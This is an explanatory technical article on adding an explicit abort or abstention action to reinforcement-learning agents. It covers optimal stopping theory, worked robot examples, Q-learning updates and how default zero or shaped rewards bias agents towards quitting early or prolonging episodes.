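# Abstention as an explicit abort action in reinforcement learning

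## Sequential decisions and the option not to act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each step the agent observes the situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. In the standard formulation, the agent must pick an action every time, even when every available action will probably fail. Abstention relaxes that requirement, usually by adding an abort action, written ⊥, which ends the agent's own attempt at the current step and triggers a fallback, such as a fresh start or a call to a human operator. The idea combines two older bodies of work, the theory of sequential decisions and a rule from pattern recognition for when a classifier should decline to answer.

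### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from six parts:

- a set of states $S$, the possible configurations of the world;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
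- a reward function $R(s, a, s')$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states.

Many tasks also set a horizon $H$, the maximum number of steps the agent may take. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If they also depend on earlier steps, one can usually add the last few steps to the state. An agent can base a decision to abort only on information in its state, so a robot whose state leaves out motor temperature cannot learn to stop when the motor runs hot.

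A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Its state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy the Bellman equation:

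$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, for the action that makes this total largest. The sum to the right of the max is $Q^*(s,a)$, so the best policy picks the action with the highest $Q^*$.

Abel's example is a textbook grid four cells wide and three high, with one cell walled off. The agent starts at the bottom left. Entering the top right cell gives a reward of +1, entering the trap just below it gives −1, all other moves give 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. One can compute the values backwards from the goal. The cell to the left of the goal has value 1, the cell before that has value 0.99, and the start, five moves from the goal, has value $0.99^4$, or about 0.96. If the floor beside the trap were so slippery that any move from that cell ended in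 the trap nine times in ten, the best move there, up and towards the goal, would have a value of $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 0.99$, or about −0.80. An agent in that cell would still have to move, although stopping with a value of zero would be better than any available move.

Agents rarely know $T$ and $R$ in advance, so they estimate values from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of $Q$ for every state and action and updates it after each step. Abel points out that it is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. A physical machine near stairs would have to fall down them repeatedly, and someone would have to carry it back up each time.

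### Episodes, absorbing states and survival

Returning the agent to an initial state is called a reset, and resets divide experience into episodes. In an episodic task, the agent acts until it reaches a terminal state or the horizon, then starts again from $\rho_0$. In a continuing task, it is never reset. One set of equations can cover both kinds of task if the end of an episode is treated as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward on every step.

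Whether the absorbing state's zero reward encourages stopping depends on the other rewards. If every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, the absorbing state has the highest value, and an agent that can end its own attempt will do so at once unless something else in the reward discourages it. If every step gives +1, stopping forfeits future reward. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, but in an episodic task it changes the value of stopping relative to continuing.

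With absorbing states, the discount factor can also be read as the probability of surviving each step. Suppose a process has no discounting but drops into the absorbing state with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. The agent collects the reward at step $t$ only if the process has avoided absorption $t$ times, which has probability $\gamma^t$. Its expected total reward therefore equals the discounted sum above, and its expected lifetime is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at the grid's 0.99. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies this to an industrial process with hourly decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 steps, so $\gamma$ is about 0.999998.

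The discount factor can be read as a survival probability even when the objective is not a sum of rewards. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with agents that must reach a target without entering a failure region, where the score depends on the best and worst moments of the path. At each step, the episode has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending immediately, in which case the current state is scored.

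A single discount factor $\gamma$ models termination as an external event that doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the example of someone shutting down a robot, and warns that the model may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. An abort depends on both, as does a rule that stops a walking robot when it falls. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* offers one fix, which is to let the discount vary with the transition, so that it stays near one on ordinary transitions and drops to zero on a transition that ends the episode.

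### Withholding a single answer

Deciding when to abstain is much simpler when there is only one decision. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimal rule for pattern recognition. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal $c$. The expected loss of answering is the probability of error, so the classifier should abstain if that probability exceeds $c$ for the most probable class, and otherwise answer with that class.

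With two classes and a reject cost of $c = 0.2$, the classifier answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) concludes that a system can follow Chow's rule without accurate probabilities, provided it gets the side of the threshold right. With two classes, abstaining is never worthwhile if the reject cost is above 0.5, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

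Deciding whether to answer or abstain is harder for some inputs than for others. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies to regions where the model cannot recover the right answer, perhaps because the classes overlap there, and more data may not help. Novelty rejection applies to inputs unlike anything in the training set. A model can be badly wrong about a novel input while assigning its answer a high probability, in which case a threshold on that probability will not reject the answer.

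Chow assigns a fixed penalty to refusal, whereas in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) the value of abstaining depends on the patient's possible outcomes. The paper studies a one-shot problem in which a policy assigns each patient a treatment, withholds it, or abstains and defers to a safe default or an expert. Abstaining earns the average of the two possible outcomes plus a small bonus $p$. Since the better option beats that average by half the gap between the two outcomes, abstaining is worthwhile whenever half the gap is smaller than $p$. The value of abstaining therefore varies from patient to patient, but the decision for one patient doesn't affect the next patient's prospects.

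### What time changes

In a sequence of decisions, earlier actions change which fallbacks remain. A robot arm that has started to tip a full glass can still set it down, but half a second later it can't. The same structure appears in maintenance and medicine. *The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a model in which a decision-maker chooses each month between doing nothing and intervening, for instance by giving a patient with kidney disease a transplant. The reward for doing nothing is one more month of life. Intervening ends the process, and its reward is the expected remaining lifetime after an intervention in that state. If the patient reaches the worst state, which is absorbing, intervention is no longer possible. The model represents death in its transitions, with a probability that depends on the patient's condition, a dependence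 that a constant discount could not express.

Waiting also brings information, which is a reason not to quit early. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat a language model's written reasoning as an MDP in which the state is the question plus the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). The question alone often gives little indication of which line of reasoning the model will take or where it might go wrong, especially when the model samples its words at random. The partial text gives more evidence, but how soon it shows whether an attempt will succeed differs from problem to problem, and a model can later change a correct intermediate answer to a wrong one, or the reverse. An agent that quits at the first bad sign gives up the attempts that would have recovered. Davidov and colleagues call this loss the "option value of waiting".

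In a sequential task, the agent must compare aborting now with continuing and keeping the option to abort later. The current chance of error, which is all that Chow's rule needs, is therefore not enough to decide. An attempt with a 40% chance of failure may be worth continuing if the agent can still abort with little loss after the next step, but worth abandoning if the next step removes that option.

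### Who ends the attempt, and what happens then

Methods that look different often share this structure but vary in who or what makes the decision. The agent may end its own attempt if ⊥ is among the actions its policy can choose. A learned critic, a separate function that predicts the outcome of a proposed action, may block the action before the agent executes it. The environment's rules may end the episode, as when a simulator stops because a robot's torso has touched the ground. An overseer, usually a person with a stop button, may also step in.

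The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues divides rejectors for classifiers in a similar way, and the trade-offs it describes carry over fairly well. A rejector that is entirely separate from the predictor can be added to any existing system, but it cannot make use of the predictor's known mistakes. A rejector that takes the predictor's output as input can use them, but it is only as good as the confidence measure it relies on. A rejector built into the predictor learns jointly with it, which can give the best results but may require a new training algorithm. An abort action inside the policy resembles the built-in kind, and a critic that inspects proposed actions resembles the kind that uses the predictor's output.

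If the environment or an overseer decides when to stop, the agent has no abort action ⊥ to choose, and stopping is part of the transition function. The agent can still learn which of its actions get it stopped. It will avoid those actions if stopping is worth less than continuing, and favor them if stopping is worth more.

After an abort, the episode may simply end in the absorbing state. Alternatively, a second learned policy may undo what the first one did, or a person may reset the scene by hand. A backup controller may bring the machine to a safe halt, or the task may pass to a person or a stronger model, which may well finish it. These fallbacks differ enormously in value, and the value of each can depend on the state. For example, cutting a drone's motors is a sensible way to abort on the landing pad, but at fifty metres it would make the drone fall.

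The abort action ⊥ ends the whole attempt, unlike termination in the options framework, which ends only one part of it. The framework builds behaviour out of reusable sub-skills, each with a termination function $\beta(s)$, the probability that it stops in state $s$ and returns control to the agent's higher-level policy. When a "walk to the door" skill stops, the agent moves on to its next skill and the attempt continues.

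### Coverage and selective failure rate

Two measures from research on selective prediction, coverage and risk, can describe the record of an agent that can decline to act. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of inputs the system accepts, and risk as its average loss on those inputs. For a sequential task, the natural unit is the episode. Coverage is then the share of episodes the agent does not abort, and the selective failure rate is the share of those that fail. A delivery robot that sets out 200 times, aborts 50 runs and fails on 12 of the other 150 has a coverage of 75% and a selective failure rate of 8%. Davidov and colleagues report the complements, abstention rate and selective accuracy, which here would be 25% and 92%.

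Neither coverage nor the selective failure rate means much alone, since a robot that aborts every run but the easiest one can have a selective failure rate of zero. Designers therefore tend to fix one quantity and improve the other, or to assign a penalty to refusal as Chow did, which is awkward when it means weighing staff time against an injury. For one-shot classification, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that penalising refusals, capping the selective risk and setting a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and if necessary randomises among those exactly on it.

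That method requires ranking whole cases by risk. An agent in the middle of an episode can use only the current state, but a coverage target applies to complete episodes, including the many steps at which the agent could have aborted but did not. Davidov and colleagues identify this mismatch as the basic difficulty in moving from classification to sequences. They give the abort action its own reward, which turns the overall target into a comparison the agent can make at every step.

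## How an abort action changes the decision problem

Adding an abort action to a Markov decision process produces a slightly larger one. The Bellman equation still holds, and it gives an exact rule for when to abort.

### Building the augmented process

The construction starts from any Markov decision process and has three steps:

1. Add a new absorbing state, $\Delta$.
2. Add ⊥ to the actions available in every other state. Choosing it takes the agent to $\Delta$ with certainty.
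3. Pay the agent an amount $G(s)$, once, when it chooses ⊥ in state $s$.

In symbols:

$$T(\Delta \mid s, \bot) = 1, \qquad R(s, \bot, \Delta) = G(s), \qquad T(\Delta \mid \Delta, a) = 1, \qquad R(\Delta, a, \Delta) = 0$$

Adding an abort action ⊥ doesn't change the transitions or rewards of the ordinary actions. The abort payoff $G(s)$ is the expected return from aborting in state $s$, including the cost and later results of the fallback. In states where aborting is physically impossible, the designer leaves ⊥ out of the available actions.

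Work on related problems uses almost the same construction. *DO-IQS* (2025), which infers an unknown payoff from someone's observed stopping decisions, defines a "stopped Markov decision process" with only two actions, stop and continue, and calls the added absorbing states cemetery points. *Optimal Observation-Intervention Trade-Off in Optimisation Problems with Causal Structure* (2023) has no extra state. Its stop action gives a reward that depends on the current state and ends the process. Both versions lead to the same values because $\Delta$ adds nothing to the return.

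A single number can represent the whole fallback after an abort. A robot might wait twenty minutes for a technician who may or may not save the load, but the agent makes no further choices during that time, so only the expected value of what follows matters to its decision. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* makes the general point that replacing a random payoff with its expected value, given the observations so far, leaves the expected return of every stopping rule unchanged. The expectation has to be conditional on the state, because a single average over all states would hide the difference between aborting on the landing pad and aborting at fifty metres.

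### The optimal abort rule

Since $\Delta$ has value zero, the action value of ⊥ is just its payoff: $Q^*(s, \bot) = G(s) + \gamma \cdot 0 = G(s)$. The best the agent can do with an ordinary action is

$$C(s) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

This is the continuation value. The Bellman equation takes the maximum over all actions, and ⊥ is now one of them, so

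$$V^*(s) = \max\big(G(s),\; C(s)\big)$$

The agent should abort where $G(s)$ exceeds $C(s)$ and continue where $G(s)$ is smaller. If they are equal, either choice is optimal. The difference $G(s) - C(s)$ is the value of abstaining.

The $V^*$ in $C(s)$ is the value in the augmented process, where the agent can still abort at $s'$ or any later state. So $C(s)$ is the value of taking one more step and then deciding again, which can be much higher than the value of committing to finish the task.

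Davidov and colleagues derive the same comparison by letting the agent abort with probability $p$. Its expected return is then $p\,G(s) + (1-p)\,C(s)$, which is linear in $p$, so it is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. An agent that maximises expected return therefore never needs to choose randomly whether to abort.

### A robot carrying a tray

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray of glasses from a start point to a doorway and then down a passage. The walk to the doorway is certain to succeed and costs nothing. When the robot enters the passage, it finds it clear or blocked with probability 0.5 each. A delivery pays +10 and a drop −20, and there is no discounting. If the passage is clear, the robot succeeds with probability 0.95, and if it is blocked, with probability 0.1. Going on is therefore worth

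$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 8.5 \quad \text{(clear)}, \qquad 0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -17 \quad \text{(blocked)}$$

The reward for aborting falls from 0 at the start to −1 at the doorway and −2 in the passage, because someone has to walk further to fetch the tray.

We can find the values by working backwards. In the blocked passage, aborting at −2 beats continuing at −17, so that state is worth −2. In the clear passage, continuing is better, so that state is worth 8.5. The continuation value at the doorway is the average of these two state values, $0.5 \times 8.5 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 3.25$, which is above the −1 for aborting there. The start always leads to the doorway, so its continuation value is also 3.25, well above the 0 for aborting at the start. The robot should therefore set out, look down the passage, and turn back only if the passage is blocked. Out of 100 errands,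 it would on average abort 50, deliver 47.5 trays and drop 2.5. Its coverage would be 50% and its selective failure rate 5%.

Now suppose that the reward for aborting in the passage is −10 instead, perhaps because the robot can't turn round there without spilling something. Aborting is still right in the blocked passage, since −10 is better than −17. But the continuation value at the doorway falls to $0.5 \times 8.5 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -0.75$. A robot at the doorway should still go on, because the reward for aborting there is −1. A robot at the start should abort, because the reward for aborting there is 0.

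The next table gives the value of abstaining, $G(s) - C(s)$, for these two cases and for a robot whose abort payoff is −2 everywhere. Aborting is right where the entry is positive.

| State | Abort pays −2 everywhere | Abort pays 0, −1, then −2 | Abort pays 0, −1, then −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −5.25 | −3.25 | +0.75 |
| Doorway | −5.25 | −4.25 | −0.25 |
| Clear passage | −10.5 | −10.5 | −18.5 |
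| Blocked passage | +15 | +15 | +7 |

Even with a constant payoff, the value of abstaining ranges from −10.5 to +15, only because the continuation value changes from state to state. A fixed penalty for refusal, like the one in Chow's rule for classifiers, therefore doesn't make the value of abstaining constant in a sequential task. Letting the payoff vary adds further differences. In the last column, the start and the doorway have the same continuation value, −0.75, but the one-point difference in payoff makes aborting correct at the start and wrong at the doorway.

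That reversal happens only in a narrow range of rewards for aborting in the passage. If that reward is $g$, with $g$ between −17 and 8.5, the continuation value at the doorway is $4.25 + g/2$. The robot should stay at the start if this value is below 0, which means $g$ is below −8.5. It should turn back at the doorway only if $g$ is below −10.5. When $g$ is between −10.5 and −8.5, the robot shouldn't begin the errand, but it should carry on if it is already at the doorway.

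### Optimal stopping

Deciding when to abort is a problem in optimal stopping, the theory of choosing when to take a given action based on observations that arrive one at a time. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces the subject to Wald's 1945 work on the sequential probability ratio test, in which a statistician collects data until the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick treated such problems from a Bayesian perspective in 1948, and Snell generalised them in 1952 to pure stopping problems, which have no statistical structure.

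In the textbook's definition, an observer sees random quantities $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ in turn. After the $n$th, the observer may stop and collect a payoff $Y_n$ or pay to see another. A stopping rule may depend only on what has been seen so far. One of the book's examples is selling a house, where an offer arrives each day and waiting a day costs a fixed amount. Suppose offers are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100,000 dollars, waiting costs 2,000 dollars a day, and the seller can't go back to an earlier offer. The best rule is to accept the first offer of at least 80,000 dollars, because at that level the expected improvement from one more offer equals the cost of waiting. In this example the payoff from stopping varies while the continuation value is the same every day, whereas for a robot with a constant abort payoff, the continuation value varies.

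If there is a last step $J$, one can solve any stopping problem by backward induction, as in the tray example. At the last step the value is the payoff, $V_J = Y_J$, and before that

$$V_n = \max\big(Y_n,\; \mathbb{E}[V_{n+1} \mid X_1, \ldots, X_n]\big)$$

This is the same abort rule, except that it depends on the whole history instead of the state. If an agent earns rewards before it aborts, $Y_n$ includes them along with the discounted abort payoff.

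The values $V_n$ form the Snell envelope of the payoffs, which is the smallest supermartingale that never lies below the payoff. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is never above its current value. The optimal rule is to stop when the envelope first equals the payoff. In the first tray example, the envelope is 3.25 at the start, 3.25 at the doorway, and then 8.5 or −2, which average 3.25. It stays level on average as long as the robot is right to continue. If aborting in the passage has a payoff of −10, the envelope is 0 at the start and −0.75 at the doorway, so a robot that sets out when it should have stopped at the start loses 0.75 on average.

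Backward induction can take a great deal of computation when the rule depends on the full history. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on approximate methods, notes that 20 observations with ten possible values each are too many, since the last step alone has $10^{20}$ possible histories. In a Markov decision process the state summarises the history, so the calculation needs one value per state and step, which is manageable for a small grid but not for a robot with a camera.

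In a classical stopping problem like the house seller's, there is only one way to continue, while a robot has many. If the policy over ordinary actions is fixed, choosing when to abort is a pure stopping problem. But the best ordinary actions may depend on whether the agent can abort later, so in general the agent has to optimise its ordinary actions and its choice of when to abort together.

### The error of ignoring later chances to abort

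Training a policy with no abort action, estimating its value $U(s)$, and then aborting wherever $U(s)$ is below $G(s)$ can make an agent abort too early. In the first tray example, the doorway's value for a robot that can't abort is $0.5 \times 8.5 + 0.5 \times (-17) = -4.25$. (The table's entry of −4.25 for the doorway is a different quantity and matches only by coincidence.) Since −4.25 is below the abort payoff of −1, the robot aborts at the doorway under this rule. The value at the start is also −4.25, which is below 0, so the robot never sets out and earns 0 per errand instead of 3.25.

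The shortcut wrongly counts the blocked passage as a loss of 17, when the robot would turn back there and lose only 2. The true continuation value exceeds the shortcut's estimate by $3.25 - (-4.25) = 7.5$, which is the probability of finding the passage blocked, 0.5, times the value of abstaining there, 15. More generally, for a fixed policy over ordinary actions, the option to abort later increases the expected return by the expected discounted gain at the moment the agent aborts.

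The robot can only get that gain if it can tell the two kinds of passage apart. With its camera off, it would know only that it was in the passage, where continuing has a value of −4.25 and aborting gives −2. It would always abort there, so it would do better to stay at the start.

The shortcut can err only by aborting too early. An agent with an abort action can always decline to use it, so $C(s)$ is never below $U(s)$, and continuing is right whenever the shortcut continues. The shortcut aborts too early exactly where $U(s) < G(s) < C(s)$. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this kind of rule hypermetropic, or long-sighted, because it compares stopping now with never stopping. According to *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, whenever the hypermetropic rule continues, following it has a higher expected return than stopping at once.

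The opposite shortcut is the myopic rule, which compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. It also stops too early here, because it compares 0 with −1 at the start and −1 with −2 at the doorway. Looking two steps ahead gives the right answer at the doorway, but at the start the robot needs to look three steps ahead, far enough to reach the end of the passage.

The fixed-time rule compares stopping now with stopping at the best fixed time in the future, including never. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* presents it as an improvement on both shortcuts. If the payoffs are certain to be 1, 0, 2 and then 0 forever, the myopic rule takes the 1, while the fixed-time rule waits for the 2. But the fixed-time rule also fails in the tray example, where aborting at the doorway yields −1, aborting in the passage yields −2 and never aborting yields −4.25, all worse than 0. No fixed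 abort time can earn the 3.25, because the robot must abort in one kind of passage and not in the other.

*Optimal stopping*, a set of lecture notes, splits the advantage of continuing in a way that makes this visible. Write $B(s) = C(s) - G(s)$ for that advantage, which is the value of abstaining with its sign reversed. With one way to continue, an immediate reward $r(s)$ and no discounting,

$$B(s) = \underbrace{r(s) + \mathbb{E}[G(s')] - G(s)}_{\text{one more step, then abort}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(B(s'), 0)\big]}_{\text{being able to choose again}}$$

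At the doorway, the first part is $-2 - (-1) = -1$, and the myopic rule uses only this part. The second part is the 0.5 chance of a clear passage times the 10.5 advantage of continuing there, or 5.25. The total is 4.25, so the robot should continue even though the first part is negative.

The notes use the same split to show when the optimal rule is a threshold. Suppose the state is a single number, such as how firmly the robot grips the tray. If the first part never falls as the grip gets firmer, and a firmer grip now makes a firm grip at the next step more likely, then each step has a cut-off at or below which the robot should abort. The cut-off may differ between steps. Without such conditions, the states where the robot should abort need not form a single range.

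How far ahead an agent has to look depends on the problem. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a statistician who estimates the rate of random events and pays a small fee for each observation. With one choice of numbers, the rules that look one and two observations ahead both stop before collecting any data, even though it would be better to take one observation and then decide whether to go on to the 41st.

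In some problems, though, looking one step ahead is enough. If there is a last step, the chapter proves that the myopic rule is optimal whenever the problem is monotone, meaning that once the rule stops, it would also stop at every later step, whatever happened in between. The chance to choose again then has no value. In the burglar problem from *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a burglar can retire at any time but loses everything if caught. If he escapes nine times in ten and the average haul is 1,000 dollars, one more burglary before retirement takes a fortune of $F$ to an expected $0.9(F + 1000)$, so he should retire once he has 9,000 dollars. Further successes would make him richer, so retiring would remain right. The tray problem is not monotone, because the myopic rule can switch from aborting to continuing after the passage is found clear.

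The hypermetropic shortcut also gives the right answer in some cases. Its estimate is exact, with $U(s) = C(s)$, if the agent can't reach any later state where aborting would be better than continuing. Even when the estimate is too low, the decision is right unless the abort payoff falls between $U(s)$ and $C(s)$. Davidov and colleagues prove a further case for language models. Their rule compares a fixed abort payoff with the value of a base model that never aborts, and it is optimal if the base model is itself optimal and its reward contains no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Adding a chosen word to a text has no random outcome, so an optimal model always continues towards the best answer still within reach, and its value stays the same along the way. If that value is below the abort payoff now, it will stay below it, so the model gains nothing by waiting to abort.

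Actual language models are not optimal, and their expected reward rises and falls as they write. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule still does at least as well as never aborting, provided the values are exact. But it can fall well short of what is achievable. The tray robot earns 0 under the rule, which is better than the −4.25 it would earn by never aborting, but it could have earned 3.25.

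One way to repair the shortcut is to evaluate the rule it produces and then apply the comparison again. Davidov and colleagues note that the problem is circular, because the right comparison depends on how the agent will abort later, and changing the abort rule changes the values. Policy iteration, a standard method, handles this by repeating the two steps until nothing changes. Because the shortcut already aborts correctly in the blocked passage, the first repetition gives a value of 3.25 for continuing from the doorway, and the second gives the same value for continuing from the start.

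This works properly only if the agent also chooses the right ordinary actions. Suppose the doorway also leads to a longer corridor with a guaranteed return of +2. A robot trained without an abort action would learn to take the corridor, because the passage is worth −4.25. A robot that can abort should choose the passage, which is then worth 3.25. If the designer adds ⊥ after training and leaves the robot's other choices unchanged, it will keep taking the corridor and never need to abort. Adding an abort action can therefore change what an agent should do in states where it doesn't abort.

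### Learning the rule with one more action

Because the augmented process is an ordinary Markov decision process, Q-learning can learn both kinds of choice at once. After taking an ordinary action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[r + \gamma \max\big(Q(s', \bot),\; \max_{a' \in A} Q(s', a')\big) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

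where $\eta$ is a small step size. After choosing ⊥, it moves $Q(s, \bot)$ towards the payoff it received, with no term for the future. If the designer already knows $G$, the agent can use $G(s')$ in place of $Q(s', \bot)$ and has nothing to learn about aborting itself. In a neural network, the change amounts to one more output.

The inner maximum has to include the abort action ⊥. With ⊥ included, when the tray robot steps from the doorway into a blocked passage, the update uses −2 and the estimate for the doorway tends towards 3.25. If a programmer leaves ⊥ out of that maximum and checks for aborts only when the robot acts, this one-line bug reproduces the hypermetropic shortcut. The update then uses −17, and the estimate tends towards −4.25.

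Premature aborting can also sustain itself during training. A few early drops may push the robot's estimate for leaving the start below 0. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would then abort at the start every time and collect no further evidence. To find out that the errand is worth 3.25, it must sometimes set out even when aborting has the higher estimate.

For large problems, the agent has to approximate the values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed a method similar to Q-learning that represents the values as a weighted sum of fixed features in *Approximate Solutions to Optimal Stopping Problems* (1996), and extended the theory to more general state spaces in *Optimal Stopping of Markov Processes* (1999). Their $Q$ is the continuation value $C(s)$, the best return attainable if the agent may not stop at the current step but may stop at any later one. The agent stops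 where the payoff is at least as large as the estimate of $Q$. They proved that the weights converge, and that the loss from using the resulting rule is at most a multiple of the smallest error the features allow. They tested the method on pricing a financial contract whose holder chooses when to cash it in, a stopping problem with a 100-dimensional state.

The proof relies on two facts. First, taking the larger of a fixed payoff and an estimate never increases the difference between two estimates, and the discount factor then shrinks it. Second, the current estimates don't affect how the process moves, because the simulation never stops. The proof doesn't carry over to an agent that chooses among several ordinary actions, because that agent changes which states it visits as it learns. A real robot also can't keep running past every point where it should have aborted, because it would break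 a lot of glasses.

Convergence can also be slow. In *Zap Q-Learning for Optimal Stopping Time Problems*, Chen, Devraj and colleagues (2019) explained why and proposed a faster algorithm, which they proved converges with the same kind of weighted features. *Solving optimal stopping problems with Deep Q-Learning* (2021) instead treats stopping problems as ordinary Markov decision processes and applies deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the action values.

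## Setting the reward for aborting

The abort payoff $G(s)$ is usually the hardest part of the augmented process to set. The machine or simulator supplies the transitions, and the task suggests most of the rewards, such as +10 for a delivery. But to set $G(s)$, the designer has to value everything that follows an abort, including a technician's time and the chance that someone else finishes the job, in the same units as the task's rewards.

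Designers often leave the reward for aborting at zero by default. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement-learning environments, notes that the typical way to represent the end of an episode is an absorbing state with zero reward. Learning libraries generally also count no value after the episode ends.

### An agent that quits at once

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +10, aborting gives 0, and there is no discounting. Finishing from $n$ steps away then gives a total of $10 - n$. An agent that starts 20 steps away would get −10 by finishing, so it aborts at once. From 9 steps away it would get +1, so it would carry on. This behaviour is optimal for these rewards. If the designer wanted the agent to make the 20-step trip, the rewards are wrong, because they make aborting at the start 10 points better than finishing.

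The designer might respond by adding 2 to every step's reward, so that each step gives a reward of 1. Finishing from 20 steps away is now worth 30, and the agent no longer quits, but it has no reason to finish quickly. With a horizon of 100 steps, it does best to wander and enter the goal on the last step, for a total of 110. With no horizon and a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ and entering the goal from one step away is worth only 11, so the agent never finishes.

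Adding a constant $c$ to the reward on every step changes the return of an episode that lasts $T$ steps by

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

or by $cT$ without discounting. If the horizon fixes $T$, this amount is the same for every policy, and the best policy stays the best. An agent that can end the episode chooses $T$ itself, so the constant becomes a payment for long episodes or a charge on them.

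The shift is harmless again if it also applies after the episode ends. With the 100-step horizon, the agent would then get the extra 2 on every step, including those it spends in the absorbing state. Finishing would give 20 for the walk, 10 for the goal and 160 for the 80 remaining steps, or 190. Aborting at the start would give 200, so the gap would be 10, as it was before the shift. A payoff of zero can therefore be interpreted only relative to the reward for an ordinary step. *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting the average reward from every reward to speed up learning in continuing tasks, and warns for this reason that doing so in an episodic task may change the problem.

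Reward shaping can also distort the choice between aborting and finishing. A common form adds the change in a potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. It is meant to speed up learning without changing the best policy, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that it can change the best policy when episodes end in states with different potentials. In the original example, shaping adds 1 for each step towards the goal, which cancels the step penalty and makes finishing from 20 steps away worth 10. If the code gives ⊥ no shaping reward, aborting is still worth 0, so the agent sets out for the goal. To preserve the original decision, the move into the absorbing state must also receive a shaping reward of 20, the change in potential from −20 to 0. Aborting is then worth 20, again 10 more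 than finishing.

### Survival bias and termination bias

Much of the evidence on implicit zeros comes from imitation learning, where the agent has demonstrations from an expert but no reward function. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a state and action came from the expert, and the agent's reward is calculated from $D$. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, describe how two common reward formulas bias the agent. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so the agent tends to prolong the episode to collect more reward (survival bias). The reward $\log D$ is never positive, so the agent tends to end the episode early to avoid more negative reward (termination bias).

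*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of survival bias with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent that steps back once from state 2 to state 1 gets almost nothing for that move, but it then earns the reward for the first move again. With the paper's discriminator values and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour has a return of about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's route. Jena and colleagues calculated that, with an idealised discriminator, looping forever has a higher return than finishing if the discount factor is above about 0.618, which it nearly always is in practice.

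The bias can be strong enough to look like learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so that it carried no information about the expert, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. With the resulting constant positive reward, the agent scored about a third as high as the expert and outperformed a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Jena and colleagues showed the opposite case in a grid where the episode ends only at the goal. An agent given a constant negative reward reached the goal in every test episode, again without using any demonstrations.

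*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed variable-length episodes from its experiments because the rule for ending an episode can reveal the task. In the simulated robotics tasks, a penalty that the agent had to learn replaced the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell.

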